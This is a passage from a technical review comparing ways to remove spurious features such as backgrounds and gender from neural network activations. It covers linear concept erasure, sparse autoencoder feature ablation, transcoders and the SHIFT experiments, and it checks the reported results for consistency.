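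On Waterbirds with a 90 percent correlation, JSE reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.8 percent, compared with 61.1 percent for LEACE and 72.4 percent with no edit. All four groups averaged between 88 and 92 percent. The correlation reduced JSE's accuracy more on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy fell from 80.9 percent with no correlation to 74.4 percent with a 90 percent correlation. Holstege and colleagues suspect that the estimates become noisier as the correlation grows.

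Holstege and colleagues also tested whether erasing a feature damages a language model that has no spurious feature to remove. They trained BERT to detect contradictions between sentences, using only examples without a final "!!", and then erased "!!" with directions fitted on data where it was correlated with the label. This should have changed nothing, but only JSE passed the test. The other methods did more damage the stronger the correlation was. On the ordinary version of the task, however, JSE was no better than LEACE. The researchers suspect that the two features overlap in BERT after training.

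Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, apply a similar constraint to many concepts at once. They add a penalty to the usual loss for fitting CAVs:

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The rows of C are the concept vectors, scaled to length one, so CCᵀ holds the cosine similarity of every pair. The penalty is zero when all pairs are at right angles. If α is too large, the vectors end up orthogonal but no longer point towards their concepts. In one network, values of α between 0.0001 and 1 gave nearly orthogonal vectors that separated their concepts as well as before, or slightly better. In the CelebA images, "pale skin" became easier to detect, but "young" became harder.

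To test removal, they added a timestamp to 40 percent of CelebA's blond images and 0.5 percent of the others. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. The timestamp was therefore correlated with both blond hair and the box, so its direction could tilt towards both. Projecting out the ordinary vector improved accuracy only slightly on test images with timestamps and reduced it significantly on clean ones. With the orthogonal vector, the network did well on both.

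Both methods assume that the concepts' true directions are at right angles, or at least close enough. Suppose the true directions of water and bird are 60 degrees apart, and the method moves its two estimates apart equally until they are at right angles. The water estimate is then 15 degrees off. Projecting it out leaves 7 percent of the water's squared length and removes 7 percent of the bird's, whereas projecting out the true direction would have left no water and removed 25 percent of the bird's. Preserving more of the bird may be worth leaving some of the water. Orthogonality also requires at least as many dimensions as concepts. Erogullari and colleagues assume far more units than concepts, but the triangle above has only two dimensions, too few for three orthogonal vectors.

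### Keeping the covariance with the task

SPLINCE extends LEACE by adding a condition about the legitimate feature. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, introduced it, at first under the name SPLICE. Besides erasing the concept, the edit must leave the covariance between the activations and the task label exactly as it was:

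PΣ_xz = 0  and  PΣ_xy = Σ_xy

Here P is the edit's matrix, Σ_xz is the covariance of the activations with the unwanted concept, and Σ_xy is their covariance with the task label. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out that this preserves the whole vector Σ_xy, which is generally a stronger requirement than preserving its length. Among the edits that meet both conditions, SPLINCE makes the smallest change.

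The second condition can make a large difference to the activations. Holstege and colleagues erased gender from a BERT model that identified professors. When gender matched the label 90 percent of the time, LEACE preserved 7 percent of the squared length of the covariance between the activations and the "professor" label, and SAL preserved 0.1 percent, while SPLINCE preserves 100 percent by construction.

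The choice between LEACE, SAL and SPLINCE makes less difference to what a classifier can learn, because all three remove the same directions and differ only in where they put what remains. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier refitted without regularisation makes identical predictions after any of them. In the water example, all three leave the same reading, −0.62aₛ + 0.78a_c. SPLINCE stretches it by a factor of about 4.6 compared with plain projection, which a refitted classifier can also do with larger weights, but the tilt towards the bird remains.

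Stretching does help when a penalty keeps the refitted weights small. With such a penalty and a strong correlation, SPLINCE beat the other two methods on both average and worst-group accuracy, but its advantage vanished as the penalty shrank. On the full set of 28 occupations, where gender is less closely tied to each label, the three methods were indistinguishable after refitting. The gap between men and women fell only from 14.2 points to about 13.

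The choice of edit matters more when nobody refits the last layer, as is usual with large language models. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models sentence openings such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the odds of "he" and "she" as the next word. They wanted to remove the effect of occupational stereotypes but keep the effect of words that specify gender, such as "waitress". The figures for Llama 2 7B show how much a one-unit increase in each score multiplies the odds of "he".

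| Edit | Stereotype | Factual gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |

All three edits removed the stereotype effect and slightly reversed it. SPLINCE also raised the factual effect well above its original level, so preserving the covariance did not preserve the behaviour. Holstege and colleagues warn that the method can distort activations because it preserves the covariance even when that requires a larger edit, and that it sometimes fails in middle layers.

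### Correcting only some inputs

All these edits apply to every input, including those where the unwanted feature is absent or legitimate. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises horses partly by the striped hurdles they jump over. Removing the hurdle direction may also weaken the network's representation of stripes, which it needs to tell zebras from horses.

The alternative, R-ClArC, runs the network once and checks a condition before editing anything. The condition can be that the network has predicted a class known to depend on the artifact, such as "horse", or that a separate detector finds the artifact in the image. If the condition holds, R-ClArC reruns the later layers on corrected activations. Otherwise, it keeps the original prediction. When several artifacts are present, it projects out the subspace that their directions span.

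They tested it on synthetic birds with added objects and on skin photographs with plasters, pen marks and reflections. They report that the condition reduced the harm to performance while keeping the networks' reliance on the artifacts low.

The benefit depends on how often the artifact appears. Few photographs contain a plaster, so the network can process the rest as before. But photographs with the artifact still get the full edit, with all the damage a tilted direction causes. In Waterbirds, a water detector would leave land images unedited, but waterbirds on water would still get the full edit.

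## Removing dictionary features instead of units

Projecting out a direction changes every input, even those without the unwanted feature. R-ClArC avoids this by running a separate check before each edit. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) builds a similar check into the edit and can represent more features than the layer has dimensions.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, computes an activation for each dictionary feature i:

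fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

Its second half, the decoder, adds up the dictionary vectors vᵢ, each of length one, in those amounts:

ĥ = b + f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + …

The sum only approximates h. The difference, ε = h − ĥ, is the *reconstruction error*. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity so that only a few dictionary features are active for any one input. The average number of active features per input is the SAE's *L0*. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

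Training the dictionary uses no labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each dictionary feature responds to. The SAEs that Joseph and colleagues trained on CLIP turned 768 units into 49,152 dictionary features. A dictionary this large can have an entry for each feature, even when the layer holds them in superposition.

### The edit

To remove a spurious dictionary feature s, the engineer subtracts its contribution:

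h′ = h − f_s(x)v_s

This is the same as setting f_s to zero, decoding, and adding the error ε back. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) adds the error back so that the edit changes only the chosen dictionary features.

Projection subtracts (w·h)w, which changes almost every activation because w·h is almost never exactly zero. Removing a dictionary feature can be more selective because the encoder's ReLU can output exact zeros. If the encoder detects the spurious feature correctly, f_s is zero whenever that feature is absent, and the edit changes nothing.

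Three features arranged in a triangle in two dimensions show how projecting out a direction differs from removing a dictionary feature. Their directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), and the first feature is the spurious one to remove. An input with the other two at full strength has activations (−1, 0). Projecting out d₁ turns this into (0, 0), which deletes both legitimate features. An encoder with weights (1, 0) and no offset computes the first feature's strength as ReLU(−1) = 0, so removing that feature from the dictionary leaves the activations unchanged.

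The encoder is less reliable when features occur together. An input with the first and second features at full strength has activations (0.5, 0.87). The encoder outputs 0.5 for the first feature instead of the true 1, so the edit removes only half of it and leaves (0, 0.87), the same result as projection. Changing the encoder's weights can't fix this. To output 1 for the first feature both alone and alongside either of the others, the weights would have to be orthogonal to d₂ and d₃, and in two dimensions only zero weights are. In a wide layer, overlaps are usually much smaller, and so are these errors.

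If the encoder underestimates how active the feature is, the edit removes only part of it. If the encoder responds when the feature is absent, the edit subtracts something that was not there and causes collateral damage.

The engineer also has to identify every feature that carries the spurious information. A Waterbirds background is either water or land, and a dictionary may have separate features for oceans, lakes, forests and bamboo. If the edit removes only the water features, a classifier can still recognise the background from the forest and bamboo features. Projecting out the difference between the water and land averages removes the part of both the water and land information that lies along that difference.

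Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, treat zero ablation of a well-trained dictionary feature as equivalent to mean ablation in the layer itself. This is roughly right for a rare feature, whose average activation is close to zero, but wrong for a feature for land backgrounds, which appear in most Waterbirds training images.

### Scoring the removal

Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark includes a score for removing spurious correlations. The test automates SHIFT, a procedure by Marks and colleagues in which a person chooses the dictionary features to remove. It has three steps:

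1. Train a linear classifier on text in which the spurious feature matches the label perfectly. The texts are biographies from Bias in Bios, where gender is the spurious feature, and Amazon reviews, where the label is the product category and the reviewer's sentiment is the spurious feature.
2. Train a second classifier to predict the spurious feature, and rank the dictionary features by how much they contribute to its output in either direction.
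3. Set the top-ranked features to zero, usually 20 of them, and test the first classifier on a balanced set without refitting it.

The score is

(A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

where A_base is the first classifier's accuracy before the edit, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended label. If these are 62, 77 and 92 percent, the score is 15/30 = 0.5.

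Karvonen and colleagues chose zero ablation because it is a strict test. Setting features to zero removes a concept completely only if the engineer has found every feature that carries it. Pushing a few features to extreme values, by contrast, can change a model's behaviour even when many other features carry the same concept.

But the score depends on one accuracy figure, so a low score could mean either incomplete removal or collateral damage. The two hypothetical edits of the biography classifier described earlier would get the same score. And because the score is computed without refitting the classifier, a high score does not show that the spurious information is gone from the layer.

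Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds and compared them mainly on Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. At the usual L0 values of 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features at the same time, scored best at removing spurious correlations. Karvonen and colleagues report a margin over other kinds of 30 to 40 percent. The original ReLU design scored worst. The Matryoshka advantage disappeared in the much smaller Pythia-160M, which they attribute to that model's weaker representation of concepts such as professions and demographics.

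A larger dictionary usually made removal worse. Going from about 16,000 to 65,000 features lowered the score for most kinds of SAE. Matryoshka and ReLU SAEs improved, though ReLU started from the lowest score. The decline persisted over a range of numbers of ablated features, so it was not just because 20 features are a smaller share of a bigger dictionary. Scores also fell with size in a separate family of SAEs with up to a million features.

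These results mainly compare SAEs with one another. On several of the benchmark's eight tasks, simpler methods did better than SAEs.

### Dictionary features in CLIP

Joseph and colleagues tested the edit on images. They split the training images by whether the spurious feature was present and selected the dictionary features whose average activation was higher by at least a threshold τ on the images that had it. They then set those dictionary features to zero in one layer of CLIP at a time. They chose τ on validation data, either strictly, by requiring both overall and worst-group accuracy to improve, or more loosely, where they prioritized the worst group and allowed the other groups' accuracy to fall by up to 4 percent.

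In their version of CelebA, the label was gender and the spurious feature was blond hair, the reverse of the task Zheng and colleagues used. The table gives worst-group accuracy in the best layer for each edit.

| Edit | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 22.4% |
| Units, strict | 78.9% | 22.4% |
| Dictionary features, strict | 81.1% | 24.6% |
| Units, relaxed | 80.6% | 22.4% |
| Dictionary features, relaxed | 86.7% | 36.6% |

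Each of the four dictionary edits raised overall accuracy slightly, so they caused no obvious unintended harm. But removal was far from complete. The relaxed edit eliminated 40 percent of the errors in CelebA's worst group and 18 percent of the errors in Waterbirds' worst group.

The strict gain on CelebA may also be only six images, since all the percentages for that group are consistent with a group of 180. Because the gain is so few images and was the best result from nearly sixty combinations of layer and dictionary, its exact size means little. Most layers improved at least a little, though, so pure chance is an unlikely explanation.

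The comparison with units is not a strong test of pruning either. The SAEs read the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect single units there to match a background. Ablating units left Waterbirds accuracy unchanged to the second decimal place in all twelve layers. The search for τ had apparently selected edits that did nothing, so the results are little evidence of what removing background units would do.

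Selecting dictionary features by average activation has the same weakness as ranking units that way, because a feature for a waterbird's bill can look like a background feature. A third experiment avoided this problem. Writing a word such as "tiger" on a photograph of something else can mislead CLIP. Joseph and colleagues added text to every image in a collection and compared the versions with and without it, so the text was not correlated with the content. They also selected any dictionary feature whose vector had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one already selected.

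This gave 495 features, about 1 percent of the dictionary. Setting them to zero raised accuracy on three sets of such images from 66 to 72, 63 to 67 and 54 to 79 percent, and lowered it by 0.7 points on ordinary photographs. The better result may be due to the cleaner selection, or written text may be easier to separate from objects than a background is from a bird. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse features such as backgrounds are best removed in early layers, before they mix with other features.

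### Transcoders and the missing groups

A *transcoder* uses the same sparse dictionary to imitate a computation. Its encoder reads the input of a feed-forward block, and its decoder predicts the block's output. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, features from one layer can also contribute to the predicted outputs of later layers:

ŷ^l = Σ W^(l′→l) f^(l′), summed over the layers l′ up to l

The weights W therefore describe how features in different layers are connected. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, used them to trace which features influence a prediction, and tried to repair a linear classifier trained on CLIP's last layer. They listed the features that mattered in training images with water, and made a second list for images with land. They assumed that features on both lists described the bird and that features on only one described the background. They then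 fixed the features they assigned to the background at their average values.

| Edit | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% |
| Random active features | 100% | 22% |
| SAE | 99% | 53% |
| SAE that keeps the largest activations | 97% | 56% |
| SpLiCE | 97% | 60% |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 95% | 71% |

SpLiCE is an earlier method that describes CLIP's last layer as a sparse mix of word meanings. For the SpLiCE row, a person removed words such as "bamboo" and "forest". The two SAEs matched the transcoder in dictionary size, sparsity and selection rule, so the comparison is fair in those respects.

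The gain of 23 points is the largest in the table, but both groups have land backgrounds. Removing the land feature should raise the "waterbird" score of every image with land. Lowering the classifier's cut-off would also classify more of these images as waterbirds. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that gets 71 percent of the waterbirds right would still get about 93 percent of the landbirds right, close to the 95 percent in the table. The random ablation lowered waterbird accuracy by 26 points, so large shifts can happen without any targeting.

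Results for the two groups with water backgrounds would show whether the edit removed the background or only moved the cut-off. Accuracy on landbirds on water should rise in the first case and fall in the second. Chen, Li and Peng followed SpLiCE in reporting only the groups on land.

The selection rule could also remove features of the bird itself. Few training images with land show a waterbird, so a feature for a waterbird's bill could easily appear on the water list alone, and the edit would remove it as background. The transcoder models only the feed-forward blocks, so background information that attention moves between image patches still reaches the classifier.

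### Models that never learned the shortcut

A removal score is useful only if the classifier relied on the spurious feature before removal. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) adapted the SAEBench score to Waterbirds and three image models (DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer). They trained a classifier on a small number of dictionary features, zeroed the ones that contributed most to the spurious correlation, and refitted the classifier on the rest.

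The models did not seem to pick up the correlation. Dhimoila and colleagues called the score noisy and uninformative, and left it out of their evaluation. The score is noisy because it divides by the gap between the oracle's accuracy and the accuracy before the edit, which can be small. If accuracy is 95 percent before the edit and the oracle reaches 96, the gap is one point, so an edit that happens to gain half a point scores 0.5 and one that loses a point scores −1.

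A score on Waterbirds should therefore be reported with the base and oracle accuracies. The three models may still represent the background, since a classifier can ignore information that is present in a layer, especially if the shape of the bird is easy to detect. The classifiers built on CLIP did have a problem to fix, with worst-group accuracies of 22 and 48 percent, but those figures come from different classifiers and can't be used to compare the edits.

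Dhimoila and colleagues suggest trying other spurious features, such as artificially coloured digits. Experimenters can make an artificial feature as predictive as they like, which keeps the denominator large, but it may be easier to separate from the legitimate feature than a natural background is.

### Removing a stereotype and keeping the demographic

A feature can be spurious for one task and legitimate for another. Gender should not affect which profession a model associates with a person, but it is relevant to whether "Maria" is usually a woman's name. Shan and Mueller tested whether an edit could remove the first use and keep the second.

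They gave the language model Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or eight professions and asked it to put a race or gender label next to each. They then ranked the dictionary features in each layer in two ways:

- *Attribution* estimates how much the log-probability of the model's answer would change if the feature were zero.
- *Correlation* measures how closely the feature's activation follows the demographic label.

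They took the top 100 features per layer from each ranking and set them to zero at the last token of the word before the answer. Before the edits, when the label came after the word, the model identified the gender associated with a name 87.3 percent of the time and the race 94.9 percent of the time. Removing features chosen by attribution reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without reducing name recognition. In one case, removing the features used to assign gender to names raised accuracy on names by 0.75 percent but lowered the bias score for professions by only 6 percent, which left most of the bias in place.

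Correlation was better than attribution for choosing which features to remove when the bias concerned the level of education that the model associated with each profession. Removing the features chosen by attribution made the overall bias worse, an effect Shan and Mueller call "prior collapse". A selection rule that works for gender may therefore not work for another attribute.

The bias score itself has a blind spot. For race and gender, it measures how far the distribution P of the model's answers is from an even split R:

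KL = Σ P(c) log(P(c)/R(c))

If this score pools the answers for all professions, as the definition suggests, a model that labels half the professions male and half female gets a perfect zero, even if it follows the stereotype every time. A model that guesses at random also scores well. Accuracy on names can detect random guessing but not a balanced set of stereotypes.

Keeping gender recognisable is the right goal for a general language model, but it leaves gender information in the layer, where a classifier refitted on biased biographies could use it.

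### Information outside the dictionary

An engineer can remove only what the dictionary represents. In Joseph and colleagues' residual-stream SAEs with 64 active features, the reconstruction explained 68 to 83 percent of the activation variance, depending on the layer. The remaining 17 to 32 percent was in the error ε, which the edit adds back unchanged. If part of the water feature is in ε, the removal is incomplete.

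The engineer could instead discard ε, which would remove any spurious information that keeping it might leave in place. But collateral damage is fairly certain, because discarding ε also removes every legitimate feature that the dictionary represents poorly, on every input. Keeping ε can still give a worse measured result. Another of Karvonen and colleagues' tests changes one fact about a city or a person and checks that the others stay the same. In that test, adding ε back often lowered the score by about 0.02.

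### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary may *split* a broad feature, such as one for water, into narrower ones for surf, ponds and harbours. Each narrow feature is easier to describe, but the engineer has to find all of them to remove the broad one completely. Karvonen and colleagues think this is why most SAEs get worse at removing spurious correlations as they grow, even while their reconstructions improve and their features become easier for a language model to describe.

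*Absorption* leaves gaps in a feature that seems complete. For example, water is visible whenever a harbour is. An accurate dictionary would activate both features, but the sparsity penalty is lower if it activates only "harbour" and includes the water in that feature's vector. The "water" feature then covers all water except harbours. Karvonen and colleagues describe a similar case in language models, where a feature for words that start with S might respond to 95 percent of them and miss an arbitrary 5 percent.

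Setting the water feature to zero would therefore leave the water in harbour images. Setting the harbour feature to zero as well would remove that water, but it would also remove boats and piers, which the task may need.

Biased training data could make this worse. In the Waterbirds training images, nearly all waterbirds appear against water, so training an SAE on these images favors waterbird features that also encode water. Joseph and colleagues trained some SAEs on Waterbirds and others on ImageNet. With 64 active features, the best worst-group accuracy under the relaxed rule was 30.2 percent for the Waterbirds SAEs and 30.8 percent for the ImageNet SAEs. Training on Waterbirds did not help, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

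### Dictionaries with the wrong sparsity

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show that an SAE can mix correlated features even when it has a dictionary vector for each of them. They generated activations from known, orthogonal features so they could check whether an SAE recovered them. The smallest test had five features, with two active on average, and the first tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, the dictionary vectors for the other four features each contained some of the first. When the first feature instead tended to be absent while the others were present, those vectors contained a negative amount of it.

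This happens because an SAE with too few active features cannot represent everything in the input. Mixing some of a frequently co-occurring feature into each vector reduces the average error. In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE limited to five active features had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the correct vectors under the same limit. The paper also proves that whenever L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so training will move away from it even if it starts there.

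Setting L0 too high also causes mixing, but less severely. With 18 active features, many of the vectors were still correct, whereas with five, every vector was affected.

Mixing two concepts in each dictionary vector causes both kinds of failure at once. Suppose water and a waterbird's shape have orthogonal directions s and c, but the dictionary vectors are 0.96s + 0.28c for "water" and 0.28s + 0.96c for "bird". A waterbird on water, s + c, is 0.81 times the sum of the two vectors. Removing the "water" feature leaves 0.23s + 0.77c, which still contains 23 percent of the water and has lost 23 percent of the bird. Water and waterbirds would be less correlated in a balanced image collection, so an SAE trained on one would be less likely to mix them.

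Reconstruction error can't be used to find the right L0, because the mixed dictionary has the lower error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average overlap between dictionary vectors instead, since mixed vectors share components. In their simulated data, this overlap was lowest at the true L0. When they used the method to choose an L0 for Gemma-2-2B, single dictionary features also predicted known concepts best at that L0. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0.

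Nobody has established the right L0 for the Waterbirds experiments. Chen, Li and Peng chose 35 as a compromise between reconstruction quality and the consistency of each feature's images. In Joseph and colleagues' SAEs with a sparsity penalty, 300 to 700 features were active on a typical image patch, compared with 20 to 50 per token in SAEs for the language model GPT-2. These figures suggest that a value borrowed from language models could be too low for images, although they depend on the strength of the penalty and so are not estimates of the true L0.

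### Features that depend on the training run or have no effect

Two SAEs trained on the same activations may learn different dictionaries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs that all ended at the correct L0 of 11. One that started at an L0 of 20 recovered the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many wrong features at the end. Both had the same final sparsity and training data, so an engineer could not have used either to tell that the second dictionary was worse.

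A list of features to remove therefore belongs to one dictionary, and the engineer has to choose the features again after retraining it. If the new run splits the water feature, the edit can leave some of it behind, and if the run mixes water with birds, the edit can damage the bird information. One successful edit is weak evidence for the method unless it also works with dictionaries from other runs. Extra training terms can make dictionaries agree more. Dhimoila and colleagues trained SAEs on different image models to give matching features for the same image, and found that they needed paired examples for only about 1 percent of the data. They did not test whether this makes removing a spurious feature more repeatable.

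A dictionary feature can also have a convincing description but no effect on the prediction, so a clear description is poor evidence that the feature plays a part in the computation. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of Pythia-1B with random weights. A language model could describe the features of these SAEs almost as well as those from the trained network, but the SAEs from the random network were much worse at removing spurious correlations.

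Connection weights can also be a poor guide to which features matter. Chen, Li and Peng used their transcoder to find the ten features most strongly connected to each of 50 ImageNet classes. When they ranked connections by weight alone, ablating those features lowered CLIP's accuracy from 60 to 48 percent. When they also considered how often the connected features were active together, accuracy fell to 22 percent. Many of the large weights had little influence because they connected features that were rarely active together.

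Removing a feature that has no effect on the output does no harm, but it leaves in place the spurious information that the classifier uses. The removal can then look complete to anyone who checks only the feature descriptions. Selecting features by average activation, as in the CLIP experiments, can lead to this error because it doesn't measure their effect on the output. Attribution estimates that effect, but only for the original network and the inputs used to compute it, and Shan and Mueller's education results show that removing features based on that estimate can still increase the bias.

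## Neurons and dictionary features compared on one biased classifier

Marks and colleagues made the most direct comparison of units and dictionary features. To stop their biography classifier from using gender, they used SHIFT, a method in which a person chooses which dictionary features to remove. For comparison, they removed the same number of neurons.

### How SHIFT works

The training biographies cover only male professors and female nurses, so their labels can't be used to separate gender from profession. SHIFT avoids this problem by having a person inspect what each dictionary feature responds to.

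The probe reads the residual stream after the fifth of the model's six layers, averaged over the words of the biography. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs at 16 points up to there. One SAE reads the embeddings, the vectors that stand for the words before any layer has processed them. The other 15 read the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream in each of the five layers. Each SAE turns 512 numbers into 32,768 dictionary features, which makes more than half a million features in total. The procedure has four steps:

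1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier. Let m be the negative log-probability of the correct label. The effect of a feature is the change in m when the feature goes to zero. Measuring this exactly would take a separate run for every feature, so Marks and colleagues averaged the gradient of m at ten points between the feature's activation and zero, and multiplied that by the change in activation. With their threshold, 67 features remained.
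2. Have a person read the passages that activate each feature most, and the words whose probabilities change most without it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession.
3. Set those 55 features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the probe on the same biased biographies, with the language model frozen.

Many of the 67 features detect gendered pronouns or names. One removed feature responds to female-related words in women's biographies and makes "husband" and "née" more likely. One retained feature responds to "RN" and "nurse".

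### The results

The first three columns below are the percentages that Marks and colleagues report for the balanced set. The last two are calculated from the profession and gender columns in the same way as for the unedited classifier earlier, assuming four groups of equal size.

| Edit | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Groups like the training data | Other two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
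| None | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 55 random features | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 99.3 | 24.3 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| 55 best-chosen neurons | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 98.7 | 52.3 |
| 55 best-chosen features | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 92.8 | 84.2 |
| None, trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

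"Best-chosen" means that Marks and colleagues used the labels in the balanced set to find the neurons or features that contributed most to classifying by gender. SHIFT doesn't use those labels, which puts it at a disadvantage in its two rows, but the 55 features picked by a person did as well as the 55 picked with labels.

The retraining row is the most impressive because the probe did not go back to using gender, even though gender still predicted the label perfectly in the retraining data. This is a harder test of removal than the SAEBench score, which involves no refit. The random row is less informative because more than half of each dictionary stayed inactive throughout Marks and colleagues' 512-token samples, so most of the random features were probably already inactive.

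One figure looks wrong. If the best-chosen features left an average accuracy of 84.2 percent in the two rare groups and 62.9 percent in the worst group, the other rare group would need an accuracy of 105.5 percent. The figures are also inconsistent if the worst group is one of the common ones. The 62.9 is therefore weak evidence that the person's choices were better than those based on the labels. The neuron row passes the same check.

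### Incomplete removal and collateral damage in the neuron row

The neuron row mainly shows that removing neurons only partly removed the gender bias. When gender pointed to the wrong profession, the classifier was still wrong almost half the time. In the rare groups, removing neurons closed 40 percent of the gap to the classifier trained on the balanced set, while removing features closed 86 percent.

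The results in the common groups also favour the feature edit, even though it lowered accuracy there by 6.5 points and the neuron edit hardly lowered it. A classifier that ignores gender should lose accuracy in these groups, because gender happened to be a correct clue there. The classifier trained on the balanced set gets only 92.4 percent in them.

Collateral damage, meaning lost information about profession, is much harder to detect. Leftover gender information can compensate for this loss in the common groups, and in the rare groups it causes the same errors as the loss does. One could check for the damage directly by training a new profession probe on balanced data before and after the edit and comparing the two.

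There are stronger signs of damage in Gemma-2-2B. Marks and colleagues mean-ablated the 43 top-ranked neurons, to match the 43 features that SHIFT removed. Profession accuracy fell from 67.7 to 65.1 percent and worst-group accuracy from 18.2 to 5.6 percent, while agreement between the classifier's predictions and gender rose from 81.9 to 84.3 percent. Removing only gender information should not increase that agreement, but removing neurons that also carried a lot of information about profession could. However, each neuron was selected because ablating it was expected to weaken the use of gender, so it is also possible that the individual estimates did not add up when all 43 were ablated together.

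### Why Marks and colleagues gave up on judging neurons

The original plan was to run SHIFT on neurons the same way as on features, with a person choosing which ones to remove. This was dropped because essentially none of the neurons were interpretable, so nobody could tell which ones were irrelevant to profession. One neuron seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to anything containing a capital letter or a number. Another had positive activations on capitalized words and negative activations on many other words with no obvious theme.

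Marks and colleagues also had machine learning researchers rate the interpretability of neurons and features from 0 to 100. The 30 neurons with the largest effects on this classifier averaged 36.0, about the same as random neurons (32.6). The 30 features with the largest effects averaged 81.5, compared with 52.8 for random features. People without a machine learning background might give different scores, but the gap between neurons and features is large.

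This is an advantage of dictionary features regardless of the results in the accuracy table. An engineer without labels that separate gender from profession has to choose units by interpreting them, which did not work for these neurons. Even the best set of neurons, chosen with the balanced labels instead, did worse than the dictionary features.

### Does the result show that the neurons were polysemantic?

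Marks and colleagues explain the results in the neuron row by saying that the neurons most involved in classifying by gender are also useful for classifying by profession. This is plausible, but other causes could produce the same results.

Removing one dictionary feature can change all 512 coordinates, while removing a neuron clears only one, so removing equal numbers of each does not alter equal shares of the layer. The 55 neurons are 0.7 percent of the roughly 8,000 in the places searched. Suppose gender were spread like the random direction in the earlier 512-unit illustration. Removing the 55 neurons would then remove about 6 percent of gender's squared length in each place if they were divided evenly, or 46 percent in one place if they were all there. Either way, most of the gender information would survive, even if none of the 55 neurons carried anything about profession.

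The same paper has evidence that ablating 55 neurons was too few. When Pythia had to choose between verb forms such as "has" and "have", Marks and colleagues could eliminate its performance by ablating a few dictionary features, but needed to ablate hundreds of neurons for the same effect. In Gemma, they needed thousands. It would be interesting to see how ablating several hundred neurons in the biography classifier affects both gender and profession.

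The edits also used different constants, fixing neurons at their averages and features at zero. This probably didn't hurt the neurons, since mean ablation keeps their constant offset. If anything, zero ablation seems to have hurt the features in Gemma. SHIFT without retraining lowered that model's match with gender to 51.5 percent, but profession accuracy was only 76.0 percent and worst-group accuracy 50.0. With groups of equal size, these figures imply 50 percent accuracy on one rare group and 99 on the other, which is what a shifted cut-off would produce. Retraining on the biased data raised profession accuracy to 95.0 percent and worst-group accuracy to 92.9, consistent with much of the damage being an offset that a new intercept could absorb.

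The most serious problem is the definition of a neuron. Marks and colleagues use the word for any coordinate of the model's internal vectors, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. They substituted these neurons for dictionary features at the same points, which were the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks and the residual stream. None of these has a privileged basis. They apparently did not consider neurons in the usual sense, which are the 2,048 values inside each feed-forward block just after its nonlinearity. Later work finds that those activations are sparser than the block's outputs.

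Mixed coordinates are therefore to be expected here, with or without superposition. The experiment shows that 55 coordinates of these vectors are a poor way to isolate gender. It is much weaker evidence about feed-forward neurons or the channels of a convolutional network.

### A wider search that may not have happened

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) describe a comparison that would address the problem of equal counts. They ablated between 1 and 200 neurons in the same classifier, again choosing those most involved in classifying by gender. They report 75.5 percent for profession, 73.2 for gender and 41.5 for the worst group.

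Those are exactly the figures for 55 neurons in the table above. Their figures for the unedited classifier and for SHIFT with ordinary dictionaries also match to the decimal, although they describe choosing the features automatically, while Marks and colleagues had a person choose them. They most likely took these rows from the earlier paper. Their table is therefore not a replication, and it does not show what the result would be with 200 neurons.

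The paper's own contribution is the *specialised SAE*, an ordinary SAE trained further on text from the domain of interest. In this experiment, the further training used 8 million tokens of general text, retrieved for their similarity to five biographies. Without retraining the probe, specialised SAEs raised profession accuracy from 88.5 to 90.2 percent and, according to Muhamed and colleagues, worst-group accuracy from 76.0 to 88.5 percent. The last figure can't be right if the groups are equal in size, because the other two columns imply an average of 86.8 percent for the rare groups, and the worst group can't exceed that average. After retraining the probe, the worst-group advantage shrank to half a percentage point.

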